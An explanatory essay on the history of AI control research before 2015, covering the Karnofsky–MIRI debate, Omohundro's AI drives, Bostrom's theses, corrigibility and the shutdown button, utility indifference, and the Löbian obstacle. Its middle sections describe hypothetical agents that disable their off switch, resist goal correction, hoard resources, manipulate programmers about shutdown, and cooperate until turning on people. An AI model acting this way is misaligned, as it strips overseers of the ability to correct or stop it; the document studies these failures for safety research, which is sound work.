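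He also disputed that software naturally only gives advice. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, because waiting for a human would be slow or expensive. Muehlhauser added that if six teams carefully built tools, a seventh could still build an agent. Karnofsky had anticipated a similar objection. He thought a programmer reckless enough to release an agent in a race for power would not slow down to apply a theory of friendliness either, so the remedy was security against such people. That answer works for the power-hungry programmer, but less well for ordinary businesses that remove a human from the process to save money.

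Yudkowsky defended the institute's silence on tools by pointing out that famous researchers and writers had proposed many different solutions, and that few of them had thought of tools first. The leading AI textbook has three and a half pages on AI risk and Friendly AI, and they don't present tools as the obvious answer. This fairly answers the charge of negligence, but it doesn't show whether tools are safer.

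### How much had to be true

Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's work would matter only if very general AI arrived in a sudden jump, before more specialised programs had changed the world and people's ability to prepare for it. A machine's intelligence would also have to be separable from its friendliness. He thought that in practice programmers judged both by the same test, calling Apple's assistant Siri intelligent when it was helpful. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use, and thought it over 90% likely that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

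Muehlhauser replied that the case needed much less than this. It assumed only that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people like, and that research can improve the odds but may take a long time. None of this requires a machine that suddenly improves itself. He added that a jump could also happen without self-improvement if computing power became plentiful before anyone found the right program, because people could then copy the first successful system billions of times. He wanted specialists who could tell which research was likely to stay relevant, not a team that worked blindly on one design for thirty years.

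This argument is stronger than the one Karnofsky had attacked, but he answered that a broad mission raises the standard for the organisation. Donors can see when an institute fails to produce a particular theory it promised, but if it promises to do whatever reduces the risk, they have to rely on their confidence in its people.

If Karnofsky's two estimates are independent, there is less than a 1% chance that the theory is both relevant and produces a good outcome. Supporters often told him that with all of humanity at stake, even a tiny chance would justify a donation. He rejected this argument as Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands your wallet in return for an absurdly large reward that you have an absurdly small chance of receiving. The institute's leaders also rejected the argument. They thought the probability was substantial, which meant that their competence mattered a great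 deal.

### Was this the right team?

Karnofsky had many criticisms of the institute's competence. It had written an enormous amount without clearly answering basic objections, and it had few impressive endorsements. Its supporters believed they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to back this up, and he worried that the belief led them to dismiss critics. Staff said the mission was urgent but spent most of their time on other things. In 2009, a former contractor had stolen $118,803, about 22% of the year's budget. An intern, Amy Willey, discovered the theft.

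The institute had a respectable reason for some of its missing achievements. In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky suggested that people with real insights into AI should be able to produce something useful and harmless, such as better speech recognition. The institute's staff feared that publishing generally useful methods would speed up the dangerous kind of AI. If they were right, they shouldn't produce the work that would best demonstrate their ability. Donors could not tell an organisation that held back for this reason from one that had nothing to publish.

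The institute mostly accepted the other criticisms. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser wrote that he had phoned the institute's advisers after he took over, and most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He made his reforms by reading what experts recommended, often in books for beginners, and doing it. Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it, and that the people he hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either. He credited earlier donors with keeping it alive long enough to find Muehlhauser. When Yudkowsky suggested that the reforms had required more money, Muehlhauser publicly disagreed and listed several that had cost very little.

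These objections had the clearest results, although the reforms had started before the critique appeared. Several people now checked the bank accounts, and the institute had a strategic plan. Three days before Karnofsky's post, it announced that its rationality training would become a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. It started monthly newsletters in August and held a first workshop on mathematical logic in November. In December it sold the Summit to Singularity University, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Karnofsky had complained of a gap between the institute's goals and its activities, and within a year it had dropped most of the activities he meant. His criticism probably strengthened Muehlhauser's position.

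His theoretical objections had much less effect. MIRI did not take up tool AI, and it kept working on the mathematics of goal-directed agents. But its new mission statement put research first and mentioned building a superhuman machine only "as necessary".

### What other donors could conclude

The institute's existing supporters kept giving. Donations rose from $664,211 in 2011 to just over $1 million in 2012 and $1.33 million in 2013. They might have risen faster without the critique, but it clearly did not cut off the organisation's funding.

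It probably mattered more to people who had never given. They would have struggled to judge decision theory for themselves, and the most thorough outside assessment they could find came from a respected evaluator who advised against donating. One commenter in *I was wondering—what fraction of people here agree with Holden’s advice* had last given to a malaria charity that GiveWell recommended, and planned to keep giving that way because the benefits were much clearer.

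Karnofsky judged the organisation separately from the cause. He thought preventing human extinction was a promising area for philanthropy and planned to investigate it. Meanwhile, he advised donors who cared about it to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could make grants once better organisations existed. He did not think donors should fund a group just because it was the only one working on a problem.

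That is sensible advice for a single donor, but if everyone follows it, a new field may never get started. Wei Dai asked Karnofsky to describe an organisation that would meet his standard, and to estimate the chance that one would appear within five or ten years if the institute's donors saved their money instead. Muehlhauser thought reforming the institute would be easier than replacing it, because it had already gathered the few people who cared. In 2012, a donor who turned the institute down had few options other than FHI, where a gift might also support work on other subjects.

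Karnofsky later changed his mind about how much support the problem deserved. He had thanked Cari Tuna, among others, for comments on the 2012 draft. She and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, would later supply most of the money for the field's largest donor.

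## 2000 to 2014: the first technical attempts and where they failed

Most technical work on the control problem before 2015 started from the argument that a machine with almost any goal will have reasons to protect itself and gather resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument at a 2008 conference, using the example of a chess-playing robot. He argued that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*, published transcript).

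### Why a chess robot would guard its off switch

Suppose the robot scores one point for each game it wins, and its owner plans to switch it off after 100 wins. If it lets him, it scores 100. If it gives up five of those wins to spend the time disabling the switch, and then wins another 1,000 games, it scores 1,095. The robot can therefore choose to disable the switch just to get the higher score, without any fear of death.

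The general argument has three steps:

1. The agent chooses whichever action it expects to lead to the highest score.
2. For almost any kind of score, it can expect to do better if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, and has more energy, materials and computing power.
3. It will therefore tend to protect itself, resist changes to its goal and gather resources.

Omohundro called these tendencies drives. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it, so he was not claiming that such behaviour is inevitable.

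Resistance to a new goal is the least obvious of the three. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books and an arsonist who wants to change its goal to burning them. A future spent burning books is terrible by the agent's present standards, so it has a reason to stop the arsonist. It has the same reason to stop a well-meaning programmer from correcting a mistake in its goal. Omohundro allowed a few exceptions. For example, an agent might benefit from adopting a taste for revenge if its rivals could see it and would then leave the agent alone.

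Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divided the case into two claims. His orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. For example, a very intelligent machine's only goal might be to calculate the digits of pi. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will still pursue some of the same intermediate goals.

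Some philosophers would object that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replied that by intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and that a machine could have these skills without whatever else moral understanding requires. This makes the thesis hard to refute but fairly modest, since it is only about whether such a machine is possible, not how likely anyone is to build one.

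Bostrom was also more careful than Omohundro about when the convergence argument applies. An agent has reason to preserve itself only if its goal concerns the future and its continued existence would help achieve that goal. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, as long as something with the same goal survives. Gathering resources makes sense only if the agent can get them easily and turn them into something useful, and powerful rivals may already have taken them.

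A modest goal does not necessarily remove an agent's incentive to keep using resources. Bostrom imagined an agent that has to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent loses nothing by using resources and has no better use for them, it never has a reason to stop.

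The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that advanced systems will choose actions by maximising a score. Omohundro defended it with the example of a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so keeps driving in circles and wasting her money. He expected a self-improving machine to find and remove every such inconsistency, because a rival could exploit it. But Bostrom pointed out that an agent has little reason to spend effort fixing inconsistent beliefs if it never expects to meet a clever bookmaker who could exploit them. The argument is therefore convincing about machines that consistently maximise a score over the long run, but less convincing about whether all advanced machines will be like that, and neither author had an experiment to settle the question.

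### What people would want if they knew more

If a machine will defend whatever goal it has, its makers need to choose the goal well. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the machine should work out what people would want if they were wiser, and do that.

He was arguing against the common idea of programming a machine with a short list of moral principles. If human psychology contains 245 separate drives and the programmers copy only ten, the machine will ignore the other 235. It may, for example, keep people safe by taking away their freedom. Training a machine to make people smile would be no better, since it might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

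Yudkowsky's alternative starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred said without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, which here is box B.

He then extended this much further. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these predicted wishes agreed. A strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%. The AI would need much more agreement to do something than to refrain from it, and if its predictions became too uncertain, it would call a programmer or shut itself down. He meant all this as a starting point. The AI might first discover that people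 would prefer a different procedure, and it would then replace itself.

Nobody could build this, though it describes what a good outcome might involve more carefully than a list of commandments does. The AI was supposed to take a complete readout of Fred's brain, or an approximate model of his mind, do "something complicated" and produce his volition. Yudkowsky did not specify that step. He joked that someone could apply the same label to a program that imagines Fred as a potted plant and interprets the waving of his leaves. In the diamond example, one can open the boxes and see whether Fred is pleased, but nobody knew how to tell a good extrapolation of a wiser humanity's wishes from a bad one.

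The proposal also needed a generally intelligent AI before it could start. Yudkowsky thought that ordinary programming was "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless" for the job, so programmers would have to teach an AI to do it. They would then need to be sure that the AI was doing what they had taught it, which is the control problem again. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* adds that human values may not converge however far one extrapolates them. Yudkowsky required the attempt to fail visibly and safely in that case, but stating this requirement doesn't explain how to meet it. He admitted that some of the remaining problems might be impossible or ill-defined, and described the essay as obsolete two days after he wrote it.

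Ten years later, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) still treated extrapolation as largely a matter for philosophers. Soares and Fallenstein thought it more promising to work on a smaller problem, value learning, in which a system infers what people want from examples, much as it might learn to recognise cats. But if the examples of good outcomes all show happy people, the system may conclude that people value human-shaped objects with happy faces, and build lots of simple puppets. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a system that would notice what its examples had left open and ask about it, but they listed how to do this as an unsolved problem.

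### The shutdown button

A badly chosen goal would matter less if people could still switch the machine off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried to design a goal that would let them. They imagined an agent with a shutdown button and set five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it.
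3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other machines, or new versions of itself, only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it gets on with its task.

The obvious approach is to give the agent one payoff for finishing the task and another for shutting down when told to. Suppose that finishing is worth 10, that the programmers will press the button with a probability of one half, and that blocking it would take effort worth 1. The agent's expected payoffs are then:

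| Payoff for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Press the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | **9** | 2 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | **20** |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | **10** |

Suppose continuing to run is worth about 10 to an agent. If shutdown is worth 2, the agent blocks its shutdown button, and if shutdown is worth 20, it presses the button itself. If it can't reach the button, it may deliberately cause harm so that its alarmed programmers press it. The agent has nothing to gain by interfering only when shutdown is also worth about 10.

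With these numbers, any shutdown payoff from 8 to 10 is safe. If blocking shutdown reduces the agent's payoff by only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.8 and 10. A more capable agent will presumably find ways to interfere that reduce its payoff less, so its designers have to set the payoffs more precisely. The value of the task can also change. For example, an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown may have far more to lose from it after winning the lottery.

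To keep the two sides equal, Soares and colleagues adapted a technique called utility indifference. Stuart Armstrong of FHI had devised it for a scenario in which a person holds a detonator, ready to blow up an AI if it turns against humanity. In *Utility indifference* (2010), he proposed making the AI value an explosion exactly as much as the alternative, so that it would have no reason to seize the detonator. Armstrong warned that a self-improving AI might find ways to undermine the arrangement.

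In the version for the shutdown button, the agent receives its ordinary task score, N, if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it receives a score for shutting down properly, S, plus a correction f:

f = (expected N if nobody presses) − (expected S if somebody presses)

If N is 10 and S is 2, f is 8 and both outcomes are worth 10. If the task becomes worth 50, f rises to 48 and both are worth 50.

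This satisfies condition 1. Once someone has pressed the button, f is a fixed bonus that the agent can no longer affect, so its best move is to shut down properly. The formula also satisfies condition 5, but unfortunately it does so by making the agent behave, until the button is pressed, exactly as if it were certain that nobody would ever press it.

An agent with that outlook has no reason to keep the button working, so the proposal fails condition 4 completely. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery. Making the machines obey the button would take time and computing power, reducing the task's value from 10 to 9.9, and f would make a shutdown worth 9.9 as well. If the agent leaves the feature out, the task is worth 10, but pressing the button would leave the machines running out of control, which the programmers score at −1,000. The correction then rises to 1,010,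 so the agent still expects 10. It won't give up even 0.1 to keep the button working, and a harsher penalty wouldn't help, because the correction would grow by the same amount.

Conditions 2 and 3 also fail when outcomes depend on chance. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent receives 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10. The correction makes a press worth 10 too, so the agent builds the arm. If someone else had built an arm that pressed the button after heads, the agent would remove it. This is harmless with a coin, but the same reasoning would lead an agent to arrange its own shutdown after any disappointment, or to influence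 its programmers so that they never shut it down after what it considers good news.

Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the coin problem. They were less hopeful about condition 4, since compensation for a shutdown is central to the method. They also saw a conflict between conditions 4 and 5. An agent is unsafe if it won't devote any resources to preserving the button, but if there is no limit on what it will devote, it may use everything it has to keep checking that the button works. They had also assumed that someone could define a proper shutdown, though it is not clear whether an AI halfway through constructing a building should stop every crane at once or spend days making the site safe.

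They rejected two easier answers. The first was to penalise the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerator to it, because the agent would still have a reason to look for forms of deception that the penalties didn't cover. The second was to make the agent uncertain about its goal so that it wants to learn from people, an idea that other researchers revived in 2016 as the off-switch game. But an agent told to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, and left to find out what satisfies them, may experiment to see whether opiates or stimulants work better. It may still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people, because its uncertainty about what satisfies them doesn't make it doubt the instruction itself.

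Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, later defended the agent in the middle row of the table, which wants to be shut down. If such an AI works out how to escape human control, it will press its own shutdown button, and its makers will learn that it had become dangerous. Goldstein argues that the incentive to manipulate people into pressing the button is less serious than Soares and colleagues feared. The idea is attractive as an alarm, at least where the AI can reach the button without hurting anyone, but it is less useful for getting a capable system to finish a long task.

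A few researchers also worked on ways to confine an AI, but Soares and Fallenstein expected that any superintelligence with a reason to escape would be hard to confine.

### Why an agent can't simply trust its successor

The construction software raises the more general question of how an AI that builds a more capable system can know that the new system is safe. In 2004, Yudkowsky said it was relatively straightforward, in theory, to keep a goal fixed in a system that rewrites itself. By 2013, he and Marcello Herreshoff had found that Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, obstructs the most natural way of doing this.

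Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some logical system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. It can't check all of the successor's future actions in advance, because if it could work them all out, the successor would not be smarter. So it has to reason in general terms:

1. My successor will do only what T proves to be safe.
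2. Anything that T proves to be safe is safe.
3. So whatever my successor does will be safe.

T can't prove the second step in general, even though most people who trust T would readily accept it. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if it can already prove P.

Suppose an agent wants to leave a bridge design to its successor, knowing only that if the successor proves the design is safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this only if it can already prove that the design is safe. The lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* explain that the agent therefore has to do the work it wanted to delegate.

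If its designers build a system that can prove that whatever it proves is true, the theorem implies that the system can prove every sentence, including "it is safe to poison the reservoir", which makes it useless as a safety check. A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable, so the agent could safely build successors with weaker logic than its own, but each generation would be able to prove less than the last.

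According to *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, the strongest partial remedies lead to contradictions, while weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination. An agent that always trusts its successor to do a job can put the job off until the successor exists, and the successor can do the same.

This theorem is a real obstacle for an agent that acts only on proofs. Its importance for actual AI is much less clear, because practical systems use probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged this objection, but replied that many of the same difficulties reappeared in early attempts to combine logic with probability. Armstrong had noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, though he didn't show that such agents could trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched basic results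 of that kind.

### MIRI's 2014 agenda

On 23 December 2014, as MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced, the institute released the agenda by Soares and Fallenstein. It set out six topics. Corrigibility and value learning were two of them, and trust in smarter successors was another. The remaining three concerned how an ideal agent should reason:

- **World models.** How should an agent learn about a world that contains the agent itself? Existing theories treated the two as separate.
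- **Decision theory.** How should it compare actions when other agents can predict what it will do? An agent that plays against an exact copy of itself knows that the copy will make the same choice. Standard reasoning about causes still tells it to betray the copy.
- **Logical uncertainty.** How should it reason about things that follow from what it knows but that it hasn't had time to work out? Someone may know exactly how a complicated machine is built and still not know where a ball dropped into it will come out.

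The connection between this work and controlling AI was not obvious, so Soares and Fallenstein explained it with the history of computer chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no position determines the next move. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers could now see what their practical shortcuts were trying to approximate. MIRI wanted a similar ideal for general intelligence.

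The comparison with chess shows why an impractical theory can be useful. But chess came with an exact definition of winning, and nobody had an equivalent definition of an AI that does what people want. Soares and Fallenstein also accepted that their theories might help people build powerful AI in general, but they expected the benefit for safe systems to be much greater.

They deliberately chose neglected subjects. They considered program verification essential, for example, but left it out because an active community was already working on it.

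The agenda's most serious weakness was its distance from the AI that people were likely to build. In the 2013 strategy conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Muehlhauser said the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He wanted something more like autopilot software, with safety built in from the beginning. Yudkowsky had never had much hope that a careless project could add MIRI's results to a finished system.

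Two young machine-learning researchers who took part, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, were not convinced. Amodei asked whether even a neural-network vision system would be unsafe as part of a larger AI. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to include one, and that he worried about the parts that choose actions or rewrite the system. Steinhardt thought statistical tests could provide more assurance than MIRI allowed. Yudkowsky replied that after 1,000 good draws from a barrel he would trust the next one, but that a system that becomes superintelligent is drawing from a different barrel, because it has options it never had during the tests. This is a strong objection to relying only on tests, but it doesn't show that proofs about an idealised agent will carry over to a neural network any better.

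Outside judgements of the agenda remained mixed. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, it cited a very positive outside review of MIRI's later work on logical uncertainty as one reason for a much larger grant. The views of most of its technical advisers still left it sceptical, and MIRI eventually concluded that this kind of research was unlikely to succeed in time.

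### Too few people, or nothing to test?

The field had very few researchers. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), the October announcement of *Corrigibility*, names the institute's Friendly AI research team as Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists six technical papers that accompanied the agenda. Four people wrote them, and Soares wrote or co-wrote all six.

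Some of the failures probably owe a lot to the shortage of researchers. Soares and colleagues had an idea for fixing the coin problem but left it for later. Nobody produced a positive result on Armstrong's point about probabilistic agents for twelve years. Resolving the conflict between preserving the button and getting on with the task required a clearer idea of what the agent should do. People could have worked on any of these problems with pen and paper in 2005, and a few dozen more mathematicians and philosophers would have made many more attempts, though they might still have failed. A lack of money wasn't always what kept them away, since MIRI had unspent reserves.

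Without an advanced AI to study, even a larger number of theorists couldn't have checked whether a procedure extrapolated people's wishes correctly, or whether real systems would maximise a score consistently enough to resist being switched off. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that without working designs it was "difficult if not impossible" to begin aligning actual smarter-than-human systems.

The closest thing early researchers had to experimental evidence was an evolved circuit from 2002. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a program that mimics natural selection to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of its solutions used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. It showed that a machine could meet its specification in a way nobody intended. But the circuit had no model of its makers and no way to resist them, so it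 couldn't show whether a more capable system would resist its makers.

Even a more advanced system might have passed its tests for the wrong reason. Bostrom pointed out that an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi may cooperate with people while that helps it calculate more digits, then turn against them when it expects to calculate more without them.

Still, researchers in 2013 had more to experiment on than MIRI's agenda suggests. Neural networks could already learn from data in ways that their makers did not fully understand, as Amodei implied when he asked about the vision system. A commenter on the LessWrong post *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the capabilities existed, and said from experience that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. MIRI had recruited mainly people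 who liked mathematics, and Steinhardt had questioned whether they had the best skills for the problem. A larger field would probably have included more people who wanted to experiment on the learning systems that already existed.

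## Why so few AI researchers worked on the problem before 2015

Established AI researchers had considered the control problem at least once. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a panel of leading computer scientists to study the long-term future of their field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell. Also on the panel were Oren Etzioni, who had co-written the 1994 call to arms about agents that do damage, and Milind Tambe, who had co-written the most direct reply to it.

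The AAAI panel talked by email and phone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. One of its three subgroups dealt with the pace of progress and the possible loss of control. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. But its members also wanted more research on how to understand and verify everything a complex system might do, which is part of the control problem.

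Horvitz and Selman wrote that scientists had reasons to feel comfortable, but they didn't say what those reasons were. They came closest when they remarked that AI researchers themselves found progress somewhat disappointing. The panel's instructions may also have influenced its answer. AAAI had asked it to address the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties, so the subgroup began with the fears of the public and of science fiction writers.

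In early 2014 GiveWell asked three senior researchers about the risks of AI and published its notes as *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014*, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* and *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014*. Mitchell and Dietterich had been on the AAAI panel, and Russell was advising a new centre at Cambridge that studied threats to human survival. The three were not a representative sample, but they had watched their colleagues ignore the subject for years and could suggest why.

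### Machines that could not see

The machines of the time were too limited to give researchers much to test or fear. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk from about five years after the panel, Selman pointed out that the field had developed planning, search and reinforcement learning on the assumption that something else would tell the system what was around it. Nothing could do this well. Even Stanley, a driverless car from 2005, was effectively blind. Dietterich told GiveWell that CALO, an assistant program from the same decade, could run for about a week before it filled its disks. Omohundro's warning about machines that gather ever more resources can't have seemed urgent to people who worked with systems like these.

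Selman recalled that the panel had favoured careful study but saw no need for immediate action. He thought many researchers had become more concerned since then, mainly because machines had finally started to see and hear. His account supports the explanation because it links researchers' growing concern to advances in AI.

Still, researchers could have done some experiments without advanced AI. Dietterich described "mixed autonomy" systems, which make easy decisions alone and refer difficult ones to a person. The main challenge is getting the machine to identify which decisions are difficult. Researchers could have worked on that with the robots and drones they already had. A machine that asks for help when it needs it should be easier to control if it later becomes much more capable.

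Russell told GiveWell that the key obstacle was the lack of a technical framework for studying the risks rigorously. He proposed sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat for one or two weeks to develop one. If he was right, starting would have cost very little, because the retreat would have taken at most about 24 person-weeks of work. He expected it to take a few more years to publish the framework and get useful results.

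### Would early work still be relevant?

Some people took the danger seriously but thought it was too early to work on it. They expected the methods behind any dangerous AI to be so different from existing ones that early safety work would be useless. Karnofsky once gave this argument a lot of weight. In 2016 he wrote for Open Philanthropy that he had changed his mind, because he now saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years and had learned about technical problems that seemed worth working on regardless of the date. By transformative AI he meant AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

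The first reason matters more than a 10% chance might suggest. Suppose present safety work has a 50% chance of being relevant if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, and only a 2% chance if it arrives later. The overall chance that the work is relevant is then:

(0.10 × 0.50) + (0.90 × 0.02) = 0.068, or 6.8%

Nearly three quarters of that comes from the early scenario, so the sceptic's argument can be a poor reason to do nothing even if it is correct about nine futures out of ten.

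For much of the period, though, the argument for delay was better than it looks in hindsight. According to Selman, the core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed vastly more data and computing power to work well. Many researchers had moved on to other methods, and the field did not predict the networks' success. So someone who set out in 2000 to make the most promising AI methods safe would probably have chosen the wrong ones. The argument had weakened by 2014, and Russell told GiveWell that it was not as strong as it had been five or ten years earlier.

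Mitchell told GiveWell that advanced AI would probably not be a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years, and that computer viruses and privacy were more serious problems. But he thought it made sense to think about the risks "at least a little bit".

In MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), Muehlhauser cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median answers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. He and Bostrom thought it would probably take longer, but Muehlhauser wanted to start safety work immediately because he expected it to take several decades. Two people who both expected human-level AI in 2050 could therefore disagree in 2014 about whether to start working on how to control it, depending on how long they thought the research would take, and there was very little evidence about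 that.

### The cost to a career

Russell told GiveWell that most AI experts worked on problems relevant to the near future, and that abstract long-term risks would distract them from their projects. A workshop he ran in the late 1990s, "The Big Picture", left him with the impression that most people in the field weren't interested in how major advances would eventually affect the world. Karnofsky wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2016 that the culture and institutions of AI research gave people little incentive to work on the risks.

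The incentives were worst for young researchers. A doctoral student or new assistant professor has only a few years to build a publication record, and Russell expected a few years to pass between the first retreat and the first useful results. The same researcher could spend those years making a speech recogniser slightly more accurate and publishing each improvement.

The career explanation doesn't account for professors with secure jobs. The members of the AAAI panel were eminent enough to choose their own subjects, but Dietterich recalled that their meeting had produced few concrete results. Etzioni's early work on safety does not seem to have hurt his career, since he was running the Allen Institute for AI twenty years later, though he had made his name mostly with other research. The evidence for the explanation is also only people's impressions. Counts of rejected papers or failed tenure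 applications would be more convincing, but so few people tried to make a career of the subject that there would be few cases to count.

### Science fiction and overpromising

Researchers also worried about their reputations. Russell said that for years the subject had belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community whose members usually lacked strong technical credentials. Some colleagues still didn't take it seriously, and others thought people who warned about advanced AI were attacking the field because they feared technology.

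The AI winters made this worse. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, an essay for the discussion website Edge, complained that exaggerated promises repeatedly led to disappointment, lost funding, failed companies and ruined careers. Warnings about superhuman machines only make sense if someone will be able to build them, so a researcher who had lived through a winter could easily hear them as another exaggerated promise. Selman recalled that the warnings came from outside AI and seemed too alarmist to the panel.

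But the subject was hardly taboo. The president of AAAI convened the panel openly, and the panel's members had an hour to present their discussions at IJCAI (2009), one of the field's main conferences. Dietterich told GiveWell that the AI community regarded safety research as legitimate, and cited Weld and Etzioni's work on Asimov's laws of robotics as an example. Although even its title came from science fiction, that work was probably respectable because it had formal definitions and an algorithm, which much of the writing about superintelligence lacked.

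Fear of ridicule can explain why researchers avoided talking about superintelligence, but not why so few of them followed up a respectable paper on how to stop software from deleting people's files.

### Grants for the next machine

According to Dietterich, funding agencies were less interested in safety than in making AI more capable. He thought grants would probably attract academics to the subject, although agencies might find the proposals hard to judge. He hoped the National Science Foundation (NSF), long a key funder of AI research, would eventually pay for such work, ideally through its computer science and social science directorates together. However, a proposal that needs the support of two departments can easily fail to get either.

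Russell told GiveWell that the NSF or the Pentagon's DARPA might fund a full research programme once a technical framework existed, but that neither was likely to before then. Researchers therefore needed a framework to get money, but might need money to find the time to develop one.

Government agencies paid for safety work on machines they expected to use soon. The military had funded some research on mixed autonomy. The US Air Force had started a programme on testing and verifying autonomous systems, but Russell expected it to concentrate on the next generation of military craft and weapons. In 2016, Open Philanthropy found that some government funders were interested in the wider risks but seemed heavily constrained.

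When the Future of Life Institute offered grants in 2015, it received about 300 applications, so a lack of money had probably kept some people from working on the problem. But by then the subject was more fashionable and AI systems were more impressive, so the same offer might have attracted far fewer people in 2005.

### Who would pay for a public good?

Even a company that believed in the danger might have had little financial reason to address it. Economists call something a public good if people can benefit from it without paying and one person's use leaves no less for others. A published method for controlling advanced AI would be a public good.

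Suppose a research programme costs $10 million and would reduce the world's expected losses from AI accidents by $1 billion. A company that would suffer 0.5% of those losses would gain $5 million from the programme, so paying for all of it would leave the company $5 million worse off. If the company instead spent the $10 million on a better algorithm that earned it $50 million, it would make a profit of $40 million.

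Ten such companies could share the cost, each paying $1 million for a benefit worth $5 million. But if the other nine were willing to pay for everything, the tenth would be better off paying nothing, and each of the ten can reason this way.

These numbers are invented, but the contrast was real. Russell told GiveWell that individual companies or researchers could gain billions of dollars from marginal improvements in AI algorithms. He also thought society would tolerate advanced AI, like nuclear power, only if people considered it safe. That gives the whole industry a reason to prevent accidents, but a good reputation shared by ten companies is also a public good, since each company benefits from it whether or not it helps maintain it.

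Mitchell found the incentives more reassuring. He told GiveWell that criminals gain from writing viruses, whereas researchers have little reason to develop an AI that might threaten society. This is a good argument that deliberate harm is unlikely, but it is less reassuring about accidents, which Mitchell thought possible in the very long run. A company can profit from a more capable system while other people bear most of the risk.

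The public-good argument works best for companies, and only for some kinds of safety. If a factory robot injures a customer's workers, its manufacturer may lose sales or have to pay compensation, so it has good reason to make the robot safer. Governments are harder to excuse, since paying for public goods is one of their main jobs. In the example, a country that would suffer 4% of the world's losses gains $40 million from a $10 million programme. It should fund the whole programme even if no other country contributes, unless its officials think the estimated benefit is more than four times the true figure. Many officials had probably never seen such an estimate, and any who asked leading AI researchers in 2009 would have heard that the danger was remote.

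### The Edge debate

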